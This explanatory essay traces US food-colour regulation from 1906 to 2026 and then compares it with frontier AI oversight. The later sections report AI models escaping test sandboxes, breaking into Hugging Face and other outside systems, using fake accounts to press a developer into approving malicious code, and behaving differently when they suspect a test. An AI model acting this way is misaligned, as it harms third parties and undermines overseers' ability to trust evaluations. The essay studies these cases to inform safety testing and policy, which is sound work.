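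How well the rules worked also depended on the quality of the tests. In *Certification of Coal-Tar Colors* (1956), Clark, who headed the FDA division that certified dyes, called the tests of that time "much more rigid and extensive" than those of 1907. The department had added butter yellow and Sudan I to the list of approved dyes, but withdrew them about six months later, in June 1919, because they gave a rash to people who handled them in quantity. This was lucky, because scientists discovered only years afterwards that butter yellow causes cancer.

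### Why dye makers wanted certificates

A batch of an approved dye could still contain poison. Manufacturers make coal-tar dyes from chemicals that are nearly all toxic, and lead or arsenic can get in from the acids and equipment. In September 1907 the department therefore offered to certify individual batches. At first it issued certificates based on two sworn analyses, one from the manufacturer and one from a competent scientist. Its own laboratory later took over the analysis, but certification remained voluntary.

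The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Food Inspection Decision No. 117* (1910) explains why a food manufacturer might insist on certified dye. Anyone could use certified dye without objection, as long as it did not hide damage or poor quality. The department warned that uncertified dyes were likely to contain arsenic and other poisons, and that it would send cases of harmful contamination to the Department of Justice. A confectioner without a laboratory could avoid most of this risk by buying a certified batch.

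Dye companies could use certification as a selling point. H. Kohnstamm & Company was advertising certified colours in a food trade journal by February 1909, so at least one company thought its customers cared about certification. Certification also favoured firms that could make clean dyes over cheaper rivals that could not. Certified dyes apparently sold well, since Jones (1916), a University of Kansas thesis, reports that they had largely replaced natural colours. By then there were eight certified dyes, because the department had added the yellow dye tartrazine.

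The threat of prosecution was weaker than it seemed. In 1923 an appeals court ruled in a case about a minute quantity of arsenic in a coal-tar dye sold by the W. B. Wood Manufacturing Company. The court required the government to prove that the arsenic was harmful in the amounts people ordinarily consumed, as the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounted in *Certified Color Indus. Comm. v. Sec'y of Health* (1956). Certification also did not cover vegetable colours, although the department had found some supposedly vegetable colours on sale containing excessive arsenic and heavy metals.

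### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Congress made certification of colours compulsory in 1938 as part of a much larger law, passed after a disaster with a medicine. Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, before sending out 633 shipments (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981).

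Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol is a poison that causes kidney failure, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the rest of the medicine. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all of the 240 gallons the company had made except about six, which patients had drunk.

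According to *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, by the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, the FDA surveyed manufacturers of sulfanilamide in the summer of 1937 after medical journals warned of possible dangers. The agency had drafted a plan for regulating the drug, but the deaths came before it could act.

Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA seized the product for its false label, because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. Commissioner Walter Campbell called the charge "technical and trivial". Ballentine writes that if the company had called its product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. That may be slightly too strong, since the official notice of the later criminal case, *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, shows that prosecutors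 also found grounds for an adulteration charge. The company's owner pleaded guilty and paid $9,300, about $89 for each death.

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 Act since 1933. The FDA built support with a travelling exhibition of dangerous and deceptive products, which a journalist called the "Chamber of Horrors" (Gordon, 2015, *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation*). Lash Lure, an eyelash tint then on sale, contained coal-tar dyes that injured and blinded customers. Disputes over wording and enforcement delayed the bill for years, but those disputes looked trivial after the Elixir deaths, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

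The Elixir deaths explain the timing of the colour provisions better than their content. The first of the 1933 bills already contained similar rules on coal-tar colours, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Congress added the rules on new drugs in response to the deaths, so those rules are much more closely connected to the Elixir.

### What the 1938 Act required

The manufacturer of a new drug had to send the government an application containing reports of safety tests. It could start selling the drug after 60 days without official approval, unless officials refused the application or took more time to study it. Drug labels also had to give the common names of all active ingredients, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*.

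Colours came under a stricter rule. Food containing a coal-tar colour counted as adulterated unless the colour came from a certified batch, and the government could certify only colours it had listed as "harmless and suitable for use in food". The list and batch certification, both previously voluntary, thus became compulsory. A prosecutor no longer had to prove that a dye might hurt anyone, only that its batch had no certificate. Gordon notes that manufacturers also had to disclose artificial colouring on the label, with exceptions for products such as butter, cheese and ice cream.

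Under the modern procedure, a manufacturer sends the FDA a sample and a fee based on the weight of the batch. It must store the batch apart from certified ones and cannot use it until the certificate arrives, usually within five working days. In 1955 the agency certified more than 5 million pounds of colour in 4,675 batches, which took over 25,000 measurements.

Certification largely solved the problem of lead. By 1956 a food dye could contain no more than 0.001% lead, or 10 parts per million. Suppose that a 5 g sweet is 1% dye by weight, which is a great deal:

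- dye: 5 g × 0.01 = 50 mg
- lead, at most: 50 mg × 0.00001 = 0.0005 mg, or 0.5 micrograms

That is exactly the maximum the FDA now recommends for a sweet of this size. The imagined Victorian sweet with 0.1% chrome yellow contained 3,200 micrograms.

The safety of the dyes themselves was much less certain. Once certification became compulsory, food manufacturers needed a list quickly, and Clark admitted that the tests behind it were "considerably less than optimum". They revealed little about the long-term effects of eating the dyes. The FDA put all 15 colours from the old voluntary list on the new one. It created a separate class for drugs and cosmetics and another for products used only on the skin, and it certified no colour for use around the eyes.

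The government also did most of the testing. Dye manufacturers had to request a listing, but the Second Circuit noted in 1956 that the industry had made no pharmacological studies of its own since 1938. Once a dye was listed, the Act gave the FDA no power over how much of it a confectioner used.

### The Halloween candy of 1950

Orange I, which the FDA by then called FD&C Orange No. 1, had been an approved colour for 43 years when orange Halloween candy made many children ill in 1950. The FDA reported that the candy was 1–2% dye, which would be 50–100 mg in a 5 g piece. *Halloween horror led to stricter food safety law*, by the Environmental Working Group (EWG), which campaigns for stricter rules on food chemicals, gives a much lower figure of up to 1,500 parts per million (0.15%). The FDA's figure is probably more accurate, since the agency investigated the dye. The manufacturer had not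 exceeded any limit on the amount of dye, because none existed.

That year Representative James Delaney also began hearings on chemicals in food. The FDA then retested its approved colours and found that three of them, Orange No. 1, Orange No. 2 and Red No. 32, were far more toxic than earlier tests had suggested. All three irritated the stomach and intestines. Popcorn coloured with Red No. 32 made 196 people acutely ill. Clark pointed out that the candy and the popcorn contained much more dye than usual, but a confectioner using a bright colour could easily add that much when there was no legal limit.

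Red No. 32 harmed animals at every dose the FDA tried. Rats often died when it made up 0.1% of their diet, and at 2% they died within a week. Dogs showed ill effects at 0.01%. The FDA found a dose of Orange No. 1 that was safe for animals, but people fell ill at doses well below it. If the agency had tested Orange No. 1 this thoroughly in 1939 but relied only on the animal results, it might still have passed the dye.

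In November 1955, five years after the Halloween illnesses, the government removed all three dyes from the list for food.

### What did "harmless" mean?

Eight dye companies and their trade committee challenged the decision. The eight included four of the five companies that made certified food colours in 1925. They argued that "harmless" meant harmless in the amounts people normally ate. Salt and vinegar can also hurt somebody who swallows enough of them. The government replied that a dye had to be harmless in itself, whatever the amount.

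The Second Circuit accepted neither definition. It applied the test from the 1914 bleached-flour case, which required the government to show only that an added substance might make food injurious, and found overwhelming evidence that these dyes might. It also refused to make the government set legal limits. The court reasoned that even if scientists could establish a safe daily dose, nobody could stop a person from exceeding it by eating several coloured foods. The three dyes went into bread, cheese, frankfurters, ice cream, soup, pickles, soft drinks, candy and many other products.

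Florida and Texas orange growers had a better case, because they used Red No. 32 only on the skins. Ripe oranges from those states can have greenish skins, and shoppers mistake them for unripe fruit. The dye made up at most 0.0034% of the peel, and somebody told Congress that a man would have to drink 5,000 gallons of orange juice a day to be harmed. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed with the growers that the dye should stay on the list for this use until the government set a safe limit. Congress had meanwhile allowed it on orange skins until March 1959.

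In *Flemming v. Florida Citrus Exchange* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision. The government admitted that it had no evidence of harm from dyed oranges. Justice Brennan held that the government needed none, because Congress had told it to judge the dye itself, not each food that contained it. A dye that poisoned laboratory animals when it made up a small part of their diet was not "harmless", and the Act gave the government no power to set a safe limit for it.

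This was a sensible reading of the statute, but it meant the FDA could only allow a dye in unlimited amounts or ban it from food altogether. In January 1957 it had removed further colours that caused ill effects at 0.1% of an animal's diet but none at 0.05%, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals' *Dyestuffs and Chemicals Inc v. Flemming*. A legal limit on the amount used might have dealt with such dyes. Applied strictly, the rule could also have removed every colour from the list, since, as Clark wrote, it is virtually impossible to prove that any substance is absolutely harmless.

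### The 1960 Amendments

Congress replaced the rule on 12 July 1960. Under the *Color Additive Amendments of 1960*, the government may not list a colour for a proposed use unless data show that the use will be safe under the listing's restrictions. The company seeking the listing must provide the data. Missing evidence now counts against the colour, as it did under Hesse's rules, but the requirement now has the force of law.

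A company's petition must describe the colour's chemistry, manufacture and intended uses, and include safety studies and an estimate of how much people will consume. The company must also supply methods for measuring the colour in food, so that the FDA can check whether manufacturers obey any limit. The law covers colours from plants, animals and minerals as well as synthetic dyes.

The Amendments also let the FDA restrict a colour to particular foods and set a maximum amount, which it had lacked the power to do in the orange case. The maximum must be no higher than is needed for the colour's intended effect. The FDA must also consider the cumulative effect of a colour and related substances in the whole diet, which addresses the Second Circuit's worry about people who eat many coloured foods. If the proposed uses would together exceed the safe amount, it can divide that amount among them.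 In the clause on candy, Congress replaced "harmless coloring" with "authorized coloring".

The law was therefore stricter about evidence, since dye manufacturers had to prove that their colours were safe, but they no longer had to prove that a colour was harmless in any amount.

The Delaney Clause made an exception for cancer. It forbids the FDA to list for food any colour that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congress had put a similar clause in its 1958 law on other food additives. Like the flat ban on chrome yellow, the clause avoids arguments about what dose is safe. But it can also ban a colour that causes cancer only in rats, or only at doses nobody would eat.

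About 200 colours were already in commercial use, and banning them all until testing was complete would have disrupted much of the food industry. So Congress listed them provisionally for two and a half years while manufacturers completed the research. It also let the government postpone the deadline for individual colours if the research was continuing in good faith.

The postponements went on for decades. In December 1984 the campaign group Public Citizen (1984) petitioned the FDA to ban ten dyes that still had provisional status for some uses after 24 years. Three of them, Yellow No. 5, Yellow No. 6 and Red No. 3, were used in food, and Americans consumed 3.4 million pounds of these a year. Public Citizen claimed that all ten dyes caused cancer. The FDA evidently disagreed about the two yellows, which it later kept on the permanent list, but the complaint about delay was fair.

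### Fifty-four years

A general requirement that manufacturers prove a colour safe came 54 years after the ban on poisonous colours. The table shows how the law treated an untested synthetic dye.

| Year | Harm that came before | New rule | Status of an untested dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Deaths from chrome yellow in buns and cakes | Congress bans poisonous colours in candy | Legal unless the government shows it might do harm |
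| 1907 | No new incident | The department publishes a list and offers certification | Still legal, but a user risks prosecution |
| 1938 | Blindness from eyelash dye; the Elixir deaths | Congress makes listing and certification compulsory | Illegal in food |
| 1960 | Illness from Halloween candy and popcorn | Companies must prove safety for each use | Illegal, unless it was already in use |

People were hurt before each of the three statutes, but the harm was more closely connected to some of the statutes than to others. Candy colours had little to do with the passage of the 1906 Act, and the worst harm before the 1938 Act came from a medicine. The illnesses of 1950 are the only case in which a dye in candy led fairly directly to tighter rules on dyes, and Congress still took almost ten years to pass them. In 1907, Wiley's bureau acted without waiting for a new scandal, though it could only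 offer advice.

### Approval is not final

The FDA can withdraw its approval of a colour if new evidence appears. By 2003 only two of Hesse's seven dyes were still on the list for food: erythrosine, now called Red No. 3, and indigo disulfo acid, now Blue No. 2. One of the best known of the others was amaranth, or Red No. 2. In the 1970s, almost seventy years after Hesse accepted the dye, Congress's auditors published a report titled *Need to Establish the Safety of Color Additive FD&C Red No. 2*. The FDA banned it in 1976.

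Red No. 3 remained approved for food until January 2025, although the FDA had concluded in 1990 that it could cause cancer, on the basis of thyroid tumours in rats. The FDA did ban the dye in cosmetics, and it banned the dye's lakes, which are insoluble pigments made from it, in food manufactured from 29 January 1990. *Food Dyes*, a report by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), put use of the plain dye at about 200,000 pounds a year.

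The difference was partly procedural. The FDA could end a provisional listing at once, but it needed a formal proceeding to repeal a permanent one, and the plain dye had a permanent listing for food. That does not excuse a delay of 35 years, which shows how slowly the FDA can act even when the law requires it to. EWG and other groups petitioned for a ban in 2022, and the FDA granted the petition under the Delaney Clause. The agency said that rats develop the tumours through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, so the ban is poor evidence that Red No. 3 gave anyone cancer.

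### Synthetic dyes in late 2026

The last of Hesse's dyes still in use may soon go out of use too. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out petroleum-based dyes, the modern successors of coal-tar colours, and to authorise four natural ones. Canti (2025), in *La FDA eliminará los colorantes alimentarios a base de petróleo*, quotes Commissioner Marty Makary as admitting that removing the dyes would not instantly make American children healthy.

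The FDA's formal actions since then have mostly removed permissions that nobody was using. In July 2026 it announced two actions against petroleum-based colours (FDA, 2026). One concerned Citrus Red No. 2, a dye for orange skins. *Deadline looms for comments on regulation regarding food dye* (Beach, 2026) reports that the industry had abandoned the dye several years earlier. In November the agency acted against three solvents used in making colours, methylene chloride, ethylene dichloride and trichloroethylene, citing the Delaney Clause and industry abandonment, according to *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026).

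None of these actions covered the synthetic dyes most common in American sweets, such as Red No. 40 and Yellow No. 5. The move away from those dyes depends largely on promises by food companies and on state laws. California voted in 2024 to ban six dyes from school food, and West Virginia has passed a ban on several dyes in all food from 2028. Hyslop (2026), in *Big Food's colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality*, reports that replacing them could raise demand for natural colours by up to 500%, with problems of supply and cost.

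### Ingredients that companies can declare safe

American law is much less strict about other food ingredients than about colours. The 1958 law on food additives also required proof of safety before sale, and defined safety as a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, according to EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws*. But it exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, a category known as GRAS. EBSCO's *Congress Sets Standards for Chemical Additives in Food* explains that these substances did not need the safety testing required for other additives.

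In practice, companies have been able to decide for themselves that an ingredient is GRAS, sometimes without telling the FDA. If they submit their evidence, they can ask the agency to stop reviewing it and still sell the ingredient. EWG, which wants to close this loophole, calculated that nearly 99% of new food chemicals reach the market through it. The figure doesn't measure how much of these chemicals people eat or the risks involved, but it suggests that the exemption has become the usual route.

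No company can approve its own colour in this way. When a manufacturer notified the FDA that it considered lutein esters, which are dark orange-brown, to be GRAS as a food ingredient, the agency replied that using them as a colour would still require approval before sale. The company could therefore add lutein esters to a food on its own judgement, but would need the government's permission to add them to the same food as a colour.

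## Are the risks of AI systems hidden in the same way?

A shopper could not see the lead in a yellow sweet. Someone who asks an AI model to tidy a spreadsheet likewise sees no sign that the model can break into computer networks, or that it sometimes ignores restrictions to finish a task. The two hazards differ in most other ways, above all in how well a test can find them.

| Property | Poisonous colour in candy | Frontier AI model |
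|---|---|---|
| Can the user see it? | No | Rarely, although some faults, such as an offensive answer, are obvious |
| Does the maker know? | Often, but some makers bought pigments under the wrong name | In part |
| Can a repeatable test find it? | Yes, for metals | In part, because results depend on the scenario |
| Does the harm depend on dose? | Yes | No single quantity corresponds to dose |
| Does it change after sale? | No | Yes, with new safeguards, tools, instructions or training |
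| Who bears the harm? | Whoever eats the candy | Users, and people who have never used the model |
| Can anyone undo it? | Officials can destroy stock, but lead did lasting damage | A company can switch off a model it hosts, but cannot recall downloaded copies |

### What the makers know

An AI model acquires most of its behaviour in training. Its developers do not write that behaviour line by line, so they have to find out what the model does by testing it and watching it work.

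AI developers can miss risks in their own systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

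That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with their models, but had not known that its models had behaved this way towards real organisations. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very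 low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

### Who gets hurt, and how much

Lead in a sweet harms the person who eats it, whereas an AI model can harm people who have nothing to do with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found this when it set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press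 a real developer to approve malicious code. A warning label on the model would not have protected that developer, who was not using it.

Testing a sweet for lead puts hardly anyone at risk, but here the test itself did the harm. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October it could resume most of its work. A law that applied only at the point of sale would not have prevented these incidents, because they all happened during testing.

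Dose has no close equivalent in AI. A sweet with a hundredth as much chrome yellow contains a hundredth as much lead, and a confectioner subject to a legal limit can look it up. The nearest equivalent for a model may be a measure of capability, but nobody knows how harm rises with it. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critic's review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the result did not cross Anthropic's next risk threshold but complained that the company had not said what number would. Mowshowitz called such assessments "a function of vibes" but conceded that they mostly lead to good decisions.

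The product can also change without a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, although Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Testers therefore need to specify the safeguards as well as the model when they report a result.

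AI is easier to control than candy in one respect. The FDA had to track down the Elixir shipment by shipment, whereas a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers almost at once. Cutting off access does nothing about copies on other people's computers, or about data that somebody has already stolen with the model's help.

### A test with temptations

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether its models respect restrictions. The testers put a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. They weaken the sandbox, give the model a routine task, and leave something outside that would help the model finish the task.

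Anthropic's Siren honeypot system includes 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never authorise it to use anything outside the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first so that the test cannot affect real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

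Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The difference is far too large to be chance, since with 1,700 independent scenarios the margin of error on the lower figure would be about 0.8 percentage points.

How good 3.1% is depends on what counts as a failure. 杨 gives two other measures for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models together. These models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used something outside it without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Someone could honestly say that the newer models reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in about a quarter of scenarios, or that they misbehaved in about 1%.

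The results also depended heavily on the instructions, whereas a chemist testing a sweet for lead will find the same amount whatever the wrapper says. When the testers described the sandbox and its rules, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. With two further precautions, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

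### Why zero failures does not mean none

Suppose a model goes through 1,700 independent scenarios without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁷⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.18%. A failure rate of about 0.18% could therefore go unnoticed, yet it would produce about 1,800 failures in a million similar tasks.

Chemists could not prove a complete absence of lead either, but they knew from the detection limit of the 1887 cake test how much a well-mixed cake might still contain, including the slices that other people would eat. The 0.18%, by contrast, applies only to tasks that resemble the scenarios, and real tasks may not. Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, which probably makes failures more frequent than in ordinary work, but they include only the temptations that the testers thought of. Anthropic warns against reading the rates as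 real-world probabilities.

### When a model suspects a test

Testing AI systems is also difficult because a model, unlike a chemical, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the UK institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

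The problem extends beyond one company. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a Singapore laboratory found the same thing in several Chinese models. O'Brien's briefing for policymakers, *Evaluation Awareness*, explains that a model could look less capable or more cooperative in testing than it would be in use.

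The 96% figure makes the results harder to interpret, but it does not mean that 96% of them are wrong, because a model can consider that something may be a test without acting on the thought. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios. (The two figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration.) If suspicion makes no difference, the model also misbehaves in 3.1% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all the failures fall in the remaining 4% of scenarios, and it misbehaves in about 78% of those (3.1/4). The second case is extreme, but we cannot rule it out from the overall rate.

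A model that suspects a test could also behave worse, because it may attack a target more readily if it believes the target is imaginary. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. We also need to know how often models suspect a test in ordinary use. If that were as often as in testing, test results would be a better guide to real behaviour.

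Anthropic has tried to measure how this awareness influences its models. It examined transcripts from an automated audit with tools that read a model's internal states, and a second AI model then scored them. The second model connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is sound, because a transcript could count towards the 43% whether awareness made the model more careful or more reckless.

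This leaves the improvement since Mythos 5 partly unexplained. Anthropic thinks training on respect for boundaries may have helped, but has not settled the cause. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. Both could be true, but the drop from 39% to 3.1% is good news for users if it comes mostly from training, whereas much of it could disappear outside the laboratory if the models are mostly recognising tests.

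### Crash tests and benchmarks

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is not limited to any particular test, because successful safety regulation needs a causal theory that connects test results with what will happen later, and nobody has such a theory for modern AI.

Their main example is car crash testing. US regulators mostly crash cars at 35 miles an hour. By Newton's second law, F = m × a, a slower crash involves less deceleration and so less force on the car. A car that protects its passengers at 35 should therefore also protect them at 20, and one test covers many crashes that nobody has staged. In drug trials, theory similarly identifies which traits matter, such as body weight, so researchers can choose patients whose results will apply to similar patients later.

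An AI model contains billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit patterns in data, and nobody can say which patterns a given answer depends on. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, some dangerous and some harmless. The toy refuses all the dangerous ones. But every dangerous request contains the word "help" and none of the harmless ones does, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. If so, it would comply with a dangerous request that didn't use the word. Real models have made similar mistakes. One tended to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a".

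A bigger benchmark does not necessarily solve this, because developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose each version of an unsafe model has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries 20 versions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Stanovsky and colleagues add that full disclosure of the training data and the design would not help much either, because people still could not work out from them what the model will do.

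They conclude that regulators should classify uses of AI by how dangerous they are, instead of classifying models. For dangerous uses, such as medical devices, a human should have to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the model scores. For games or spam filters, a warning label would be enough.

They are right that passing a benchmark cannot guarantee safety, but their claim that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour is too strong. A random sample of real requests gives some evidence about similar requests, just as a poll can predict an election without a theory of why people vote. The evidence gets weaker when use changes, when the dangerous requests are rare or when the model recognises the test. Anthropic's system cards had described the two faults before anyone knew of the incidents. That is modest evidence that testing can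 reveal the kind of harm to expect, though "motivated reasoning" is broad enough to fit many incidents.

The contrast with older products is also less sharp than the crash test suggests. Newton's law does not guarantee that an airbag will open in a slow crash. Food dyes fit the argument even less well, since animal tests failed to predict the dose at which Orange No. 1 made people ill. AI evaluations are more like those animal tests than like the assay for lead, which was so useful because doctors already knew what lead does to people.

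### Could Hesse's rule apply to a general-purpose model?

Hesse had only incomplete tests when he chose the permitted dyes of 1907, and he rejected any dye they left in doubt. His approach is the best reply to Stanovsky and colleagues. A test that cannot prove a product safe can still give good grounds for refusing it, and a regulator who counts doubt against a product does not need a test that guarantees safety.

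If regulators applied the rule to whole AI models, though, it would ban every frontier model, because some doubt remains about all of them. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Hesse also rejected dyes with contradictory test results, and results for AI models can conflict too. The same Claude model can do badly or well on Siren depending on a few lines of instructions. A regulator could still reasonably refuse a model that nobody had tested.

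Hesse could be strict because the few dyes he accepted still gave confectioners a wide range of colours. A dye also has only one use. A general-purpose model may translate letters, write software and search for security flaws, so a ban based on doubts about its searching for flaws would also stop the translation and programming.

The rule is more practical if a regulator applies it to particular uses and permissions. Doubt about whether a model will stay inside its sandbox is a good reason to keep it away from live credentials or to have a person approve its actions, but not to stop it translating letters. Anthropic already does something like this voluntarily. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. The older model is comparable to a permitted dye, although its safety is not certain either.

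This approach depends on keeping the permitted uses separate from the others, which was easier with dyes. The FDA allowed Citrus Red No. 2 on orange skins, and it could get into a frankfurter only if somebody added it. A model with access to a computer can sometimes reach things nobody meant to give it. In Siren's tempting scenarios, even the newest models tried to reach such things at least a fifth of the time.

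## Has AI followed the same path from hazard to exposé to law?

By early December 2026, Americans had learned of two demonstrations that frontier models can break into computer systems. The hazard and the publicity resemble those in the candy story, although AI companies revealed much of the hazard themselves. The Trump administration had responded with an executive order, an emergency restriction and a set of voluntary promises, but Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI.

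### A hazard that its maker announced

The first news of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came from some of the more than 3,000 internal files that Anthropic exposed on 26 March 2026 after wrongly marking them as public, according to Tauschek (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*.

Twelve days later, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview itself and wrote that the model's capabilities could "reshape cybersecurity". The company also launched Project Glasswing, in which Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others would help secure critical software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Anthropic wrote this in a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

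Anthropic published 244 pages on the dangers of its own model, which no Victorian confectioner did for chrome yellow. It had a good reason to warn the people who defend computer systems, but it also had a commercial one, since calling a model dangerously capable advertises its capability. Few outsiders could check the claim at the time. Still, Anthropic gave up immediate sales, and its partners included competitors with little reason to exaggerate its success. Three months later, a rival's models provided much stronger evidence that the hazard was real.

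### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems, and the following Tuesday OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible (TechCentral.ie). OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, then broke into its production database to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the task, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

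OpenAI said its security team had noticed the unusual activity. Hugging Face had also detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and was already investigating when the two companies made contact.

On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. It did not name the services publicly but promised to notify their owners, Fortune (2026) reported. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents under test had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's 21 July statement had not mentioned earlier warning signs.

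The public learned of the incident from the company the models had attacked and the company that built them, not from an investigative reporter. OpenAI also brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had caught it and was free to publish. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI or a whistleblower to reveal what had happened. Samuel Hopkins Adams could compare a chemist's analysis of a medicine with its advertisement because anybody could buy the medicine, but journalists can't buy an unreleased model to test it.

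### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

Kevin Hassett was responding to Mythos when he said on 6 May that new models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government reported that the White House was considering a vetting system to protect business and government networks. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) suggested that the reviewer might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that was already preparing to evaluate models before release.

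The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft order in May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before wider release, while some in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* that President Trump shelved an earlier version and signed a new one less than two weeks later.

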